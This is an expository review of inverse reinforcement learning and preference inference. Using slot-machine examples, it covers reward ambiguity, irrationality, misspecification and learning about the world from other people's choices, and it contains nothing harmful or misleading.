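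One family of these alternatives is called potential shaping. Suppose the slot machines stand at the end of a corridor and each step of delay discounts rewards by 10%. Add a bonus of 0.9 for entering the corridor, a penalty of 1 for leaving it, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step spent waiting there. If someone walks straight through, the penalty for leaving comes one step after the bonus, so it is worth 0.9 at the time of entry and the two cancel. Waiting doesn't change the total either. The person's best plan therefore stays the same, and an observer who watches them walk to the machines can't tell whether they like corridors. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the best plan unchanged for any function Φ of the state.

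If the observer also has to work out how rational the person is, the ambiguity becomes much worse, as a no-free-lunch result shows.

### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant that will act in the same environment as the person it observed, with the same options, doesn't need to know which of the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour under the softmax model is true, because the same policy is best under all of them. *Invariance in policy optimisation and partial identifiability in reward learning* (Joar Skalse et al., 2023) generalises this point by comparing how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves and how much each use of the reward can tolerate.

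Potential shaping is safe in every environment as long as the reward depends on where the agent ends up. But an observer may have attached the 0.9 bonus to trying the corridor door, since in the old building that always led into the corridor. If someone locks the door, the agent can collect the bonus without ever receiving the later penalty that offset it. A robot planning with this reward would try the locked door forever, because 0.9 per step adds up to 9 after discounting and a chocolate bar is worth only 1.

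New options cause the same problem. Suppose the observer has seen the person choose only between A and B. The chocolate lover values A 0.3 more than B, and so does someone who scores chocolate at 0.8, crisps at 0 and nuts at 1, so the two will choose between A and B with identical frequencies. When C is added, the second person slightly prefers it, valuing it at 0.68 and A at 0.66. An assistant that had wrongly attributed the second person's scores to the chocolate lover would play C for them and get them 0.25 per play instead of 0.80. The same would happen if C had always been there but only the assistant could choose it.

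### Watching in more than one environment

The observer would have avoided that mistake by seeing the person choose among all three machines. Those choices would have revealed two differences in value instead of one, which is enough, given what these machines contain, to determine each food's score up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for planning problems. If an observer sees softmax behaviour in two environments with the same reward, or under two different discount rates, it can usually recover the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ enough in where actions lead that a false v that fits the first cannot fit the second. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix rank test for this requirement, which an observer can run in advance. It also gives conditions under which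 the observer can plan well in a new environment without having identified the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer that can design its own environments needs very few of them, since the number of experiments grows only logarithmically.

The two-environment result requires the observer to know how heavily each person discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) dropped that assumption in a toy problem with two experts. For every guess at their discount factors, there was a reward function that reproduced their behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks.

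The traditional argument for IRL is that a learned reward transfers to new environments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward stays valid. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show that how well the reward transfers depends on where the observer learned it. They generated small random environments, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's shortfall from the best possible policy in the worst of those 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100.

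| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some training environments alike, others isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| IRL, ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. An imitation method trained across several environments scored 4.91 in the first column, so variety in the data explains much of the improvement there. The same method scored 24.47 in the second column, where choosing the environments well made the largest difference.

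The learner chose the environment it expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward it was still unsure of. In a second experiment, with mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that rotation reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that cannot reach a goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same. The experiments used small environments and experts whose degree of randomness the learner knew. No amount of data removes errors about parts of the reward that none of the training environments involve.

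### Doing better than the person

Once an observer has a reward function, it can look for a better policy than the one it watched. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred the preferences of simulated agents that chose imperfectly, then computed the best policy for those preferences. The new policies satisfied the agents' own preferences significantly better than the agents' behavior had.

In the slot machine example, an imitator can already beat the person by always playing their favourite machine. The inferred reward becomes useful when someone installs a fourth machine that gives chocolate 90% of the time and nuts 10%. An imitator has no record of the person playing this machine to copy, but an assistant that has inferred the person's love of chocolate can work out that the machine is worth 0.9 to them and play it straight away.

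### Preferences left behind in the world

An observer can sometimes infer preferences without seeing anyone act. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a door without telling it to avoid the vase on the shortest path. Alice has lived in the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The unbroken vase is therefore evidence that she wants it intact. A basket of apples beside a tree is likewise evidence that she wants apples, since someone must have put them there. Dust on the vase is only weak evidence about her preferences, because it would settle there whatever she wanted.

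Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, treats Alice as a softmax chooser and asks how probable the present state s₀ would be under each reward θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), summed over all past paths that end in s₀.

It then looks for the reward that makes s₀ most probable. In the slot machine example, suppose an observer arrives after the person has left and finds the wrapper from a single play. A chocolate lover's play produces chocolate 58% of the time and a nut lover's 15%, so a chocolate wrapper raises the observer's belief that the person loves chocolate from 50% to 80%. Seeing the person play machine A would have raised it to 94%. The wrapper is weaker evidence because any of the three machines might have produced it.

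The inferred reward can conflict with what Alice asks for. If her room is messy, the algorithm will not infer that she values tidiness, even when she has just told the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the inferred reward to the one the designer specified, with a weight to balance them, though they think a robot should ideally ask Alice. They tested the method only in small grid worlds that the robot had a complete model of. The method also learned little about a vase far from Alice's usual routes, since she was unlikely to break it anyway.

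### Options the person never had

A messy room may also mean that Alice was unable to clean it. IRL compares what a person did with what they could have done, which the observer has to judge. The options the observer believes were available are called the choice set.

Suppose machine A is out of order and the observer doesn't know. The chocolate lover now chooses between B and C, and in ten plays would typically pick B eight times and C twice. The observer assumes A was available throughout, so it treats the fact that the person never chose A as evidence against a preference for chocolate. Starting from even odds, it ends up more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of nuts. After the same ten plays, an observer that knew about the fault would be about 1,800 to 1 in favour of chocolate.

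*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies this problem in robot arms for people with disabilities. Someone uses a joystick to show the arm how to carry a cup of coffee, but the controls are so awkward that even their best attempt spills most of it. If the robot assumes they could have produced any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee, because many other movements would have spilled less.

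The robot will inevitably get the person's choice set somewhat wrong, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask which error is safer. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the options can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. If it thinks the person had only one option, that option is the best available under every possible reward, so the robot can't use the choice to tell rewards apart.

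The robot therefore compares each demonstration only with variations that the person could surely have produced, such as noisier versions and versions with fewer or steadier joystick movements. Most of these spill even more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students taught a robot arm three tasks using controls that prevented them from showing what they wanted. The method estimated their goals more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL, and the students rated it higher.

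The experimenters had built the limitations into the tasks, which suits a method that assumes each demonstration is the best the person can do. If a skilled user tilted the cup on purpose to pour out some of its contents, the same robot could wrongly conclude that they wanted the cup upright.

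## Separating preferences from mistakes and ignorance

The robot that misreads the deliberately tilted cup goes wrong because it settled in advance how much of the person's behaviour to blame on the controls. Every IRL method makes some assumption of this kind. Preference inference instead estimates wants, beliefs and errors together:

P(wants, beliefs, errors | choices) ∝ P(choices | wants, beliefs, errors) · P(wants, beliefs, errors).

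IRL is the special case in which the observer starts out certain about the beliefs and the errors.

### A tin of anchovies

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man called Ben who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, he may want tuna and believe the tin contains it, or he may have meant to take the tuna and grabbed the wrong tin. An assistant that shops for him should buy anchovies only if he wants them.

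As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shelf holds one tin of each. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben prefers anchovies, a 5% chance that he has the two tins mixed up, and a 2% chance that he picks up the tin he didn't mean to take.

| Explanation | Belief before the choice | Chance of taking the anchovies | Belief after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants anchovies, knows which tin is which | 9.5% | 98% | 60% |
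| Wants tuna, has mixed up the tins | 4.5% | 98% | 29% |
| Wants tuna, knows which tin is which | 85.5% | 2% | 11% |

An IRL observer that assumed Ben's knowledge was correct would put the chance that he wants anchovies at 84%. The observer's prior information about Ben matters just as much. If it had initially put the chance that he prefers anchovies at only 1%, the mix-up would now be the most likely explanation, at 63%.

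If Ben took anchovies a second time, the observer could nearly rule out a slip, because people seldom make the same slip twice. The observer still couldn't tell an unusual taste from a lasting mix-up, since either would lead Ben to choose anchovies every week. But Ben will presumably open the tin. If he takes the tuna the following week, and the observer assumes that opening the tin cleared up any confusion, the chance that he wants anchovies falls to 3%. An observer that models both beliefs and tastes can learn from a change of behaviour, because evidence usually changes people's beliefs but not their tastes.

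### Temptation on the way to lunch

People also make systematic errors when they know all the facts. Evans and colleagues modelled a bias toward immediate rewards, called hyperbolic discounting, by dividing the value of a result *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 1 and a step of one day, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. By the thirtieth day, they prefer the $100.

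In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose, for illustration, that a doughnut gives her 10 at once and takes away 8 one step later, while lunch at the café gives her 8 one step after she arrives. The shop is three steps away and the café five. At the start, with the discount rate k set to 1, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 to her and the café 8/7 = 1.1, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café 8/4 = 2, so she goes in. Alice is a "naive" planner, who expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. A "sophisticated" planner would foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

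The observer considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of planner, and works out how probable the observed walk is under each. Alice's walk suggests that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut. When the observer saw one person choose doughnuts on two walks and the café on a third, it gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

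Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split remains possible. In another experiment, people who did not know what the walker liked or believed wrote their own explanations of a single walk. Their three most common explanations were also the model's top three, and people mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The comparison shows that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but not whether either is right, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to check against.

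Abels and colleagues use the same approach to study language models that play repeated games. They estimate the model's preferences together with the parameters that govern how it turns preferences into moves, then average over those parameters. The resulting estimate is less certain because it allows for several explanations of the model's play.

### One policy, many explanations

These conclusions depend on the observer's starting beliefs about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data makes those beliefs unimportant.

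They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. They then make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer still has to split that policy into a planner and a reward, and for every possible reward function there is some planner that produces exactly the observed policy. At the slot machines, a person who always plays A might fit any of these descriptions:

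| Planner | Reward | What an assistant serving that reward would play |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Chocolate 1, crisps 0.5, nuts 0 | A |
| Picks the worst option | Chocolate −1, crisps −0.5, nuts 0 | C |
| Plays A whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Any machine |
| Picks the best option | 1 for the act of playing A, 0 for any other act | A, even if the person has mixed up the machines |

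Choosing the worst option under −R always gives the same result as choosing the best under R. The softmax formula has the same symmetry, since exp(β·V) equals exp((−β)·(−V)). Watching the person in new environments therefore helps only when the observer already knows how rational the person is. If someone installs a fourth machine, the rational chocolate lover and the anti-rational chocolate hater will treat it the same way.

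The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. An observer that assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out that reward function.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that someone is an anti-rational chocolate hater seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring the Kolmogorov complexity of a planner and reward together, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

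Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is very short, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two rows of the table come close to this limit, because a programmer could write either of them by adding a line or two to the policy's program. The anti-rational pair differs from the true pair by two minus signs, so it is about equally complex. Preferring simpler pairs therefore cannot separate a person's values from their exact opposite, and it ranks explanations with almost no content among the best.

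Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. If the conjecture is false, the true pair and the empty ones would be tied on simplicity.

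The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair already. Including a program's running time in the measure of complexity does not remove the problem either.

### What follows, and some replies

An observer needs at least one assumption that it could not have learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern which choices count as reasonable and which as mistakes. A softmax model with a positive beta already includes the normative assumption that people tend towards what they want rather than away from it, which rules out the anti-rational explanation.

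People's values may still be knowable, and some assumptions may still be better than others. People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. A designer could try to identify these assumptions and build them into an AI system. For example, the system could assume that regret is usually a sign of a mistake, or that people choose better when they are calm and well informed. But someone has to decide which assumptions to use, and people with different values may not agree on them.

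One objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and they too could construct empty divisions, such as a "law" that merely lists everything that happens. But an engineer needs only the predictions, so two divisions that predict the same events in every situation are equally useful. An assistant has to act on the reward it infers, and two planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour can lead it to do opposite things.

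A more radical reply is that people may have no reward function for an observer to find. In that case, "Ben wants tuna" is a useful summary of how he acts, feels and speaks, and other summaries may also be correct. This makes the lack of a single "true" answer less troubling in theory, but the assistant still has to choose a tin, so it needs some way to decide which of Ben's actions to treat as mistakes.

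Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are exact opposites in this game, and her call fits both, but she would reach it by different steps, relying on her cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. An observer that could read those steps could tell which aim she had, provided it knew what each part of the calculation stood for, which is itself hard to work out in a human brain.

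Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data. One method starts with a planner close to softmax and adapts it to fit the behaviour. The starting point is the normative assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier work on learned biases faced significant practical difficulties.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

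An observer with sensible assumptions about how people choose will still get some details wrong. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The mismatch between how the observer assumes people choose and how they actually choose is called misspecification, and it can do serious damage without making the observer's predictions much worse.

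Suppose someone has a week to write a report and waits until the last day. The observer assumes that a person who cares about the report starts it on any given day with probability 70%, and a person who doesn't care with probability 10%. Starting from even odds, six days of waiting make it 729 to 1 that the person doesn't care. Even after they write the report on day seven, the odds are still about 100 to 1. Now suppose the observer knows that the person procrastinates, and that if they cared they would start with probability 10% on each of the first six days and 90% on the last. The waiting then doesn't change the odds, because the person is equally likely to wait whether or not they care. Once they write the report on day seven, the odds are 9 to 1 that they care.

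Long plans make the problem worse. Suppose a pianist practises scales on 99 evenings and gives a concert on the hundredth. A model that assumes the pianist loves scales correctly predicts 99 of the 100 evenings. A model that includes the concert, but gets a few details of the practice schedule wrong, can predict fewer evenings correctly. A developer who chose the model with the more accurate predictions would then get the pianist's values wrong, and an assistant using that model might keep suggesting scales after the concert.

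Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much assuming softmax choice harms inference about preferences when simulated people have other biases. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a person with a short planning horizon walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond that horizon. The softmax observer takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, while an observer that knew about the short horizon would not.

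The size of the error in the human model may matter less than its kind. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove a discouraging result for tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose real reward is very far from the one the observer infers. This person has a peculiar bias towards precisely the actions in the record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They then prove a more hopeful result:

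average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the real ones. The constant c measures how strongly the choices distinguish between rewards. The result requires the log-probability of each action to form a single smooth hump when plotted against the reward. For instance, as the value of chocolate rises, a person must not become less likely to choose it and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

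Their simulated people overestimated their control over events, undervalued later rewards or misjudged a spacecraft's engines. In each case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people landing the simulated spacecraft, who tended to crash before reaching the pad because they misjudged gravity. The observer's estimate of their goal steadily improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people really played. The test was easy in one important respect, because the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

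Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing which actions are best, while two sets of tiny rewards can be close together yet make opposite actions best. Their own measure depends on how the two reward functions rank policies, and runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

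By this measure, no continuous model of choice, including softmax, can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In the slot machine example, with a beta of only 0.05, a chocolate lover plays A, B and C on 33.8%, 33.3% and 32.9% of turns, and a nut lover on 32.9%, 33.4% and 33.8%, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. Under the measure, this mistake is a complete reversal, but it does little harm if these people hardly care what they eat, and real harm only if they care a great deal and choose carelessly.

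Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a value at which the inferred and true rewards have little in common. Suppose the observer in the corridor example thinks each step of delay discounts rewards by 10%, when the true figure is 11%. The observer cannot rule out a bonus of 900 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving, because these cancel out at 10%. At 11% they leave a surplus of 10, which is worth more than any chocolate bar. A small mistake about how the world works has a similar effect. An error in beta only rescales the rewards, so it does not cause this problem.

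These results allow for hidden rewards as large as 1,000, but few people have preferences that strong about corridors. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. The disagreement with Hong and colleagues is therefore partly about which cases to worry about, since the worst-case theorems cover every conceivable person and the experiments cover a few plausible biases in problems with very few unknowns. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues proved an intermediate result. Their method learns a reward from a demonstrator, and if the demonstrator's objective is slightly mistaken, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as that mistaken objective does.

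Better models of people would reduce the problem. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021), a review written for engineers, describes a contest to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, and a mixture of classic theories did equally well with less data. However, all these models predict choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who predicts choices perfectly. The review also describes "resource rationality", which treats many biases as the best use of limited time and attention. An observer could use this as its normative assumption, since it gives a principled reason to expect some mistakes and not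 others.

### Watching someone who is still learning

A person who starts out ignorant often learns while the observer is watching. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for this case, which depend on what the observer may assume about how the person learns.

The weaker assumption concerns regret, the total by which the person's rewards fall short of what the best option would have given them. A "no-regret" learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Almost any sensible way of learning meets this condition. Suppose a newcomer who loves chocolate plays B ten times, C ten times and A eighty times. Each play of B gives 0.3 less reward than A, and each play of C gives 0.55 less, so the regret after 100 plays is 8.5.

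An observer can do nearly as well as this newcomer by a very simple method. At each step, it guesses that the person's previous choice was the best one. Its loss at each step then equals the person's loss one step earlier, apart from the first guess, which can cost at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the person's regret after T steps is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most

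1 + f(T).

In the example, that is 9.5, or less than 0.1 per play. In a task with many situations, the observer needs one blind guess for each, so the 1 becomes the number of situations. The guarantee amounts to one for imitation with a short delay, and it doesn't ensure that the observer will do better than the person.

The observer cannot recover the full reward under this assumption, because someone who always plays machine A has no regret whether they love what it gives or like all the machines equally. Any scores the observer guesses will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step for at least one of these people.

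The stronger assumption is that the person makes softmax choices with a known beta, based on estimates of the rewards that approach the truth over time. The observer can then pool all the choices so far and turn the share p(a) of plays on each option into a score:

R(a) = (1/β) · [log p(a) − average of log p over all options] + a constant.

Suppose the chocolate lover plays at random for 30 turns and then follows the usual softmax pattern. The true values of A, B and C are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25. After 100 plays, an observer that knows their average typically estimates 0.69, 0.48 and 0.38, because the random plays make the machines look more alike than they are. After 1,000 plays, the estimates are 0.79, 0.49 and 0.27.

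Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough. Their bound on this error has one part for the observer's limited sample of choices and another for the person's early errors. Both parts grow when some option is very unlikely to be chosen, so a skilled person who rarely chooses the bad options reveals little about how bad they are.

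Two further statements are conjectures that, for a softmax learner, some method can also keep the predicted softmax policy close to the ideal one, both in a single situation and across many. If they are true, guarantees about finding the best action would also follow.

The results are all theoretical, and they apply only to people who eventually learn the truth. Someone who permanently confuses A with C never becomes either kind of learner, so the results don't cover them. Hong and colleagues simulated spacecraft pilots at various stages of training, with an observer that assumed they were already near-perfect. The error in the inferred goal was small for pilots who were almost trained and larger for those with more training left.

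### Inferring values from other values

People have many preferences they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen the cousin near one. He infers this from the cousin's likely interest in staying healthy. He proposes that AI systems should also infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour.

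The proposal relies on the fact that people want many things as a means to something else. In a simplified form, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't],

where r(o) is how much the person cares about o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that the person believes o affects. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 6 to her as a means of avoiding flu, and 5 if she rates a sore arm at −1. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth −1. An observer can also reason backwards, from seeing Miriam get vaccinated to her dislike of flu, and from there to how she would feel about a new flu drug.

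De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL misses this because it would record "being vaccinated" as rewarding in itself. The criticism applies to an observer whose model of the world omits flu. An observer whose model includes flu can attach the reward to staying well, and IRL already computes an action's value from its consequences. The harder problem is that Miriam's choice alone doesn't show which reward is right. Someone could find out by offering her a pill that prevents flu equally well and seeing whether she still wants the injection.

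The proposal is most useful for unfamiliar situations, where neither past behaviour nor data about similar people is much help. De Font-Reaulx expects that an AI system could infer people's horror of an unprecedented catastrophe from how much they value the ordinary things it would destroy. But any errors the system starts with carry over into its inferences. If it wrongly believed Ben loved anchovies, it would also misjudge which restaurants and recipes he would like. The system also needs to know what the person believes and to get their basic values from somewhere, so the method still needs a normative assumption. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, but no experiment showing how well the inferences work in practice.

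He also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. The formula can represent this with one value for smoking given what the person believes and a lower one given the facts, but it doesn't determine which one the assistant should serve.

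## Learning about the world from agents who want different things

A nut lover who sees a chocolate lover play machine A has no reason to copy them, but the choice is still evidence about what the machine contains. Outcome inference makes use of that evidence. The observer takes the person's tastes as known, works out which contents would make the choice likely, and then values those contents by its own tastes:

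P(contents | choice, tastes) ∝ P(choice | contents, tastes) · P(contents).

Suppose the nut lover has the list of contents but thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has swapped A and C. A and C are then each worth 0.475 to it on average, so its best choice is B, which is worth 0.5. Now suppose it watches a person who it knows loves chocolate and knows what the machines contain. That person would play A with probability 78% if the list is right and 5% if the machines were swapped. Seeing the person play A once therefore raises the probability that the list is right from 50% to about 94%. Machine C is now worth 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.20, or about 0.72, to the nut lover, and A is worth only 0.23. The nut lover should therefore play C, even though the person chose A.

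Averaged over everything the person might have played, one observation raises the nut lover's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.68 per play. Complete knowledge would raise it to 0.75. The same observation doesn't help someone who wants only crisps, because B gives the most crisps whether or not anyone swapped the other two.

The calculation was easy because only two arrangements were possible. Without a list of possible arrangements, one person's choices are consistent with more of them. A machine worth 0.5 to the chocolate lover could contain only crisps, or equal parts chocolate and nuts. The chocolate lover doesn't care which, so an observer can't tell from their choices, but to someone who wants only crisps the first machine is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. The chocolate lover's choices also can't distinguish a machine full of nuts from an empty one. An observer that inverts the person's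 ranking ignores this ambiguity, but one that infers outcomes can at least account for the uncertainty and give the machine a middling value.

### When neither the tastes nor the facts are known

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of economic research, points out that a vegetarian learns something different from another vegetarian's choice of restaurant than from a meat-lover's. An observer who doesn't know which kind of diner it is watching has to infer both the diner's tastes and the restaurant's menu from the same choice. The slot machine example shows how badly this inference can fail. Suppose the observer thinks the person is equally likely to love chocolate or nuts, and still gives even odds that A and C have been swapped.

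| Person's tastes | Machines | Chance of playing A | Belief after one play of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves chocolate | As listed | 78% | 48% |
| Loves nuts | A and C swapped | 74% | 46% |
| Loves chocolate | A and C swapped | 5% | 3% |
| Loves nuts | As listed | 5% | 3% |

The chance that the list is right has risen from 50% to 51%, so the nut lover plays B again. Separating the first two explanations would again take about 600 plays. If C had exactly A's proportions of chocolate and nuts, but swapped, no number of plays would be enough.

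The observer has still learned how the two unknowns are connected. If it later sees the person buy chocolate in a shop, it can use the earlier play of A to conclude that the list is about 94% likely to be right. An observer that instead assumes the person shares its own love of nuts concludes, with the same confidence, that the list is wrong and the machines have been swapped. It then plays A and gets 0.20 per play, the same as it would have got by always copying the person's favourite.

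Watching many people act doesn't necessarily help an observer learn about the world. The survey describes a model in which people act one after another, each with a private hint about the true state of the world. Half want their action to match that state, and half want it not to. Whatever the truth is, the first person is equally likely to take either action, so the second learns nothing from it, and neither does anyone later. Economists call this confounded learning. It differs from a mistaken herd, in which everyone copies an early error, because people keep relying on their own hints.

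More variety in tastes can solve the problem. In a model by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers discussed in the survey, each option has a value common to everyone plus a private value that varies continuously from person to person. If private values vary over a wider range than the common value can, some people are always close to indifferent, and their private hints decide what they choose. Every action then carries some information, and the crowd eventually learns the common value. In a comparison the survey reports, people far down the line were more likely to be right when the crowd's tastes varied than when they were identical. People who all want the same thing soon start copying one another, so their actions stop revealing new information.

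These results assume that everyone knows how tastes are distributed, even if nobody knows any particular person's tastes. Frick, Iijima and Ishii studied a model in which people choose repeatedly and observe one another at random. They found that an arbitrarily small error about the distribution compounds until people are nearly certain of one state of the world, whatever the truth is.

Confounded learning is delicate because it requires the observed action to be equally likely in each possible state. *Fragility of Confounded Learning* (2021) shows that public changes in payoffs can upset this balance, even when people's preferences differ widely. For example, the crowd at the slot machines might be half chocolate lovers and half nut lovers, all of whom know the contents. If the list is right, A gets 41% of their plays and C gets 40%, so an observer would learn almost nothing from the totals.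 If everyone then learns that the chocolate bars have doubled in size and are worth twice as much to those who like them, chocolate lovers choose much more consistently, and the shares become 51% and 37%. Had the machines been swapped, C would get the 51%, so an observer could now find the chocolate by counting plays, without knowing what any individual likes.

### Watching strangers play for snacks

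Collette and colleagues avoided the confounding by teaching participants the other players' tastes in advance. Each participant first ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs of them. The experimenters then created two artificial players, one with tastes similar to the participant's and one with dissimilar tastes, and used staged video to present them as real men called Franky and Andrew. Participants watched each player choose between foods and then recalled his preferences. Everyone got the rankings right and could say which player resembled them. The experiment can therefore show how people use tastes they already know, but not whether they could have worked out the tastes and the machines' contents together.

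Fifty people took part, and 43 remained after exclusions for head movement and technical problems. In a brain scanner, they watched each player use three slot machines that dispensed three foods in fixed but unknown proportions. The computer offered two of the machines at a time. Participants watched the player choose on two thirds of the turns and chose for themselves on the rest. They never saw any food come out, even after their own choices, though they knew the player saw what he won. To give them a reason to choose well, the experimenters told them they would be given, and asked to eat, a food from one of the machines they had picked.

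Collette and colleagues compared several accounts of how participants learned. In the imitation model, the observer raises the value V of a machine each time the player chooses it, by the same rule as in value shaping. This would fail with the dissimilar player, so the researchers let the observer partly or wholly reverse the values before choosing:

V_self = (1 − θ)V + θ(1 − V).

The observer copies the player when θ = 0 and inverts his preferences when θ = 1. Another version of the model also lowered the value of the machine the player did not choose. Another competing model learned how the player ranked the machines, but nothing about the foods in them.

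The outcome-inference model estimates how often each machine dispenses each food. An exact calculation would have to consider every sequence of foods the player might have received, because he was still learning about the machines himself. The model approximates this by raising its estimate that a machine contains foods the player likes when he picks it, and lowering that estimate when he rejects it. It then applies the observer's own tastes to the estimates. The researchers treated the sizes of these adjustments as free parameters and fitted them to the choices.

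Participants learned from both players. How often they chose their own best, middle and worst machines correlated with how often the player chose his, at 0.7 for the similar player and 0.6 for the dissimilar one. They chose their best machine about equally often in both conditions, but with the dissimilar player they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often.

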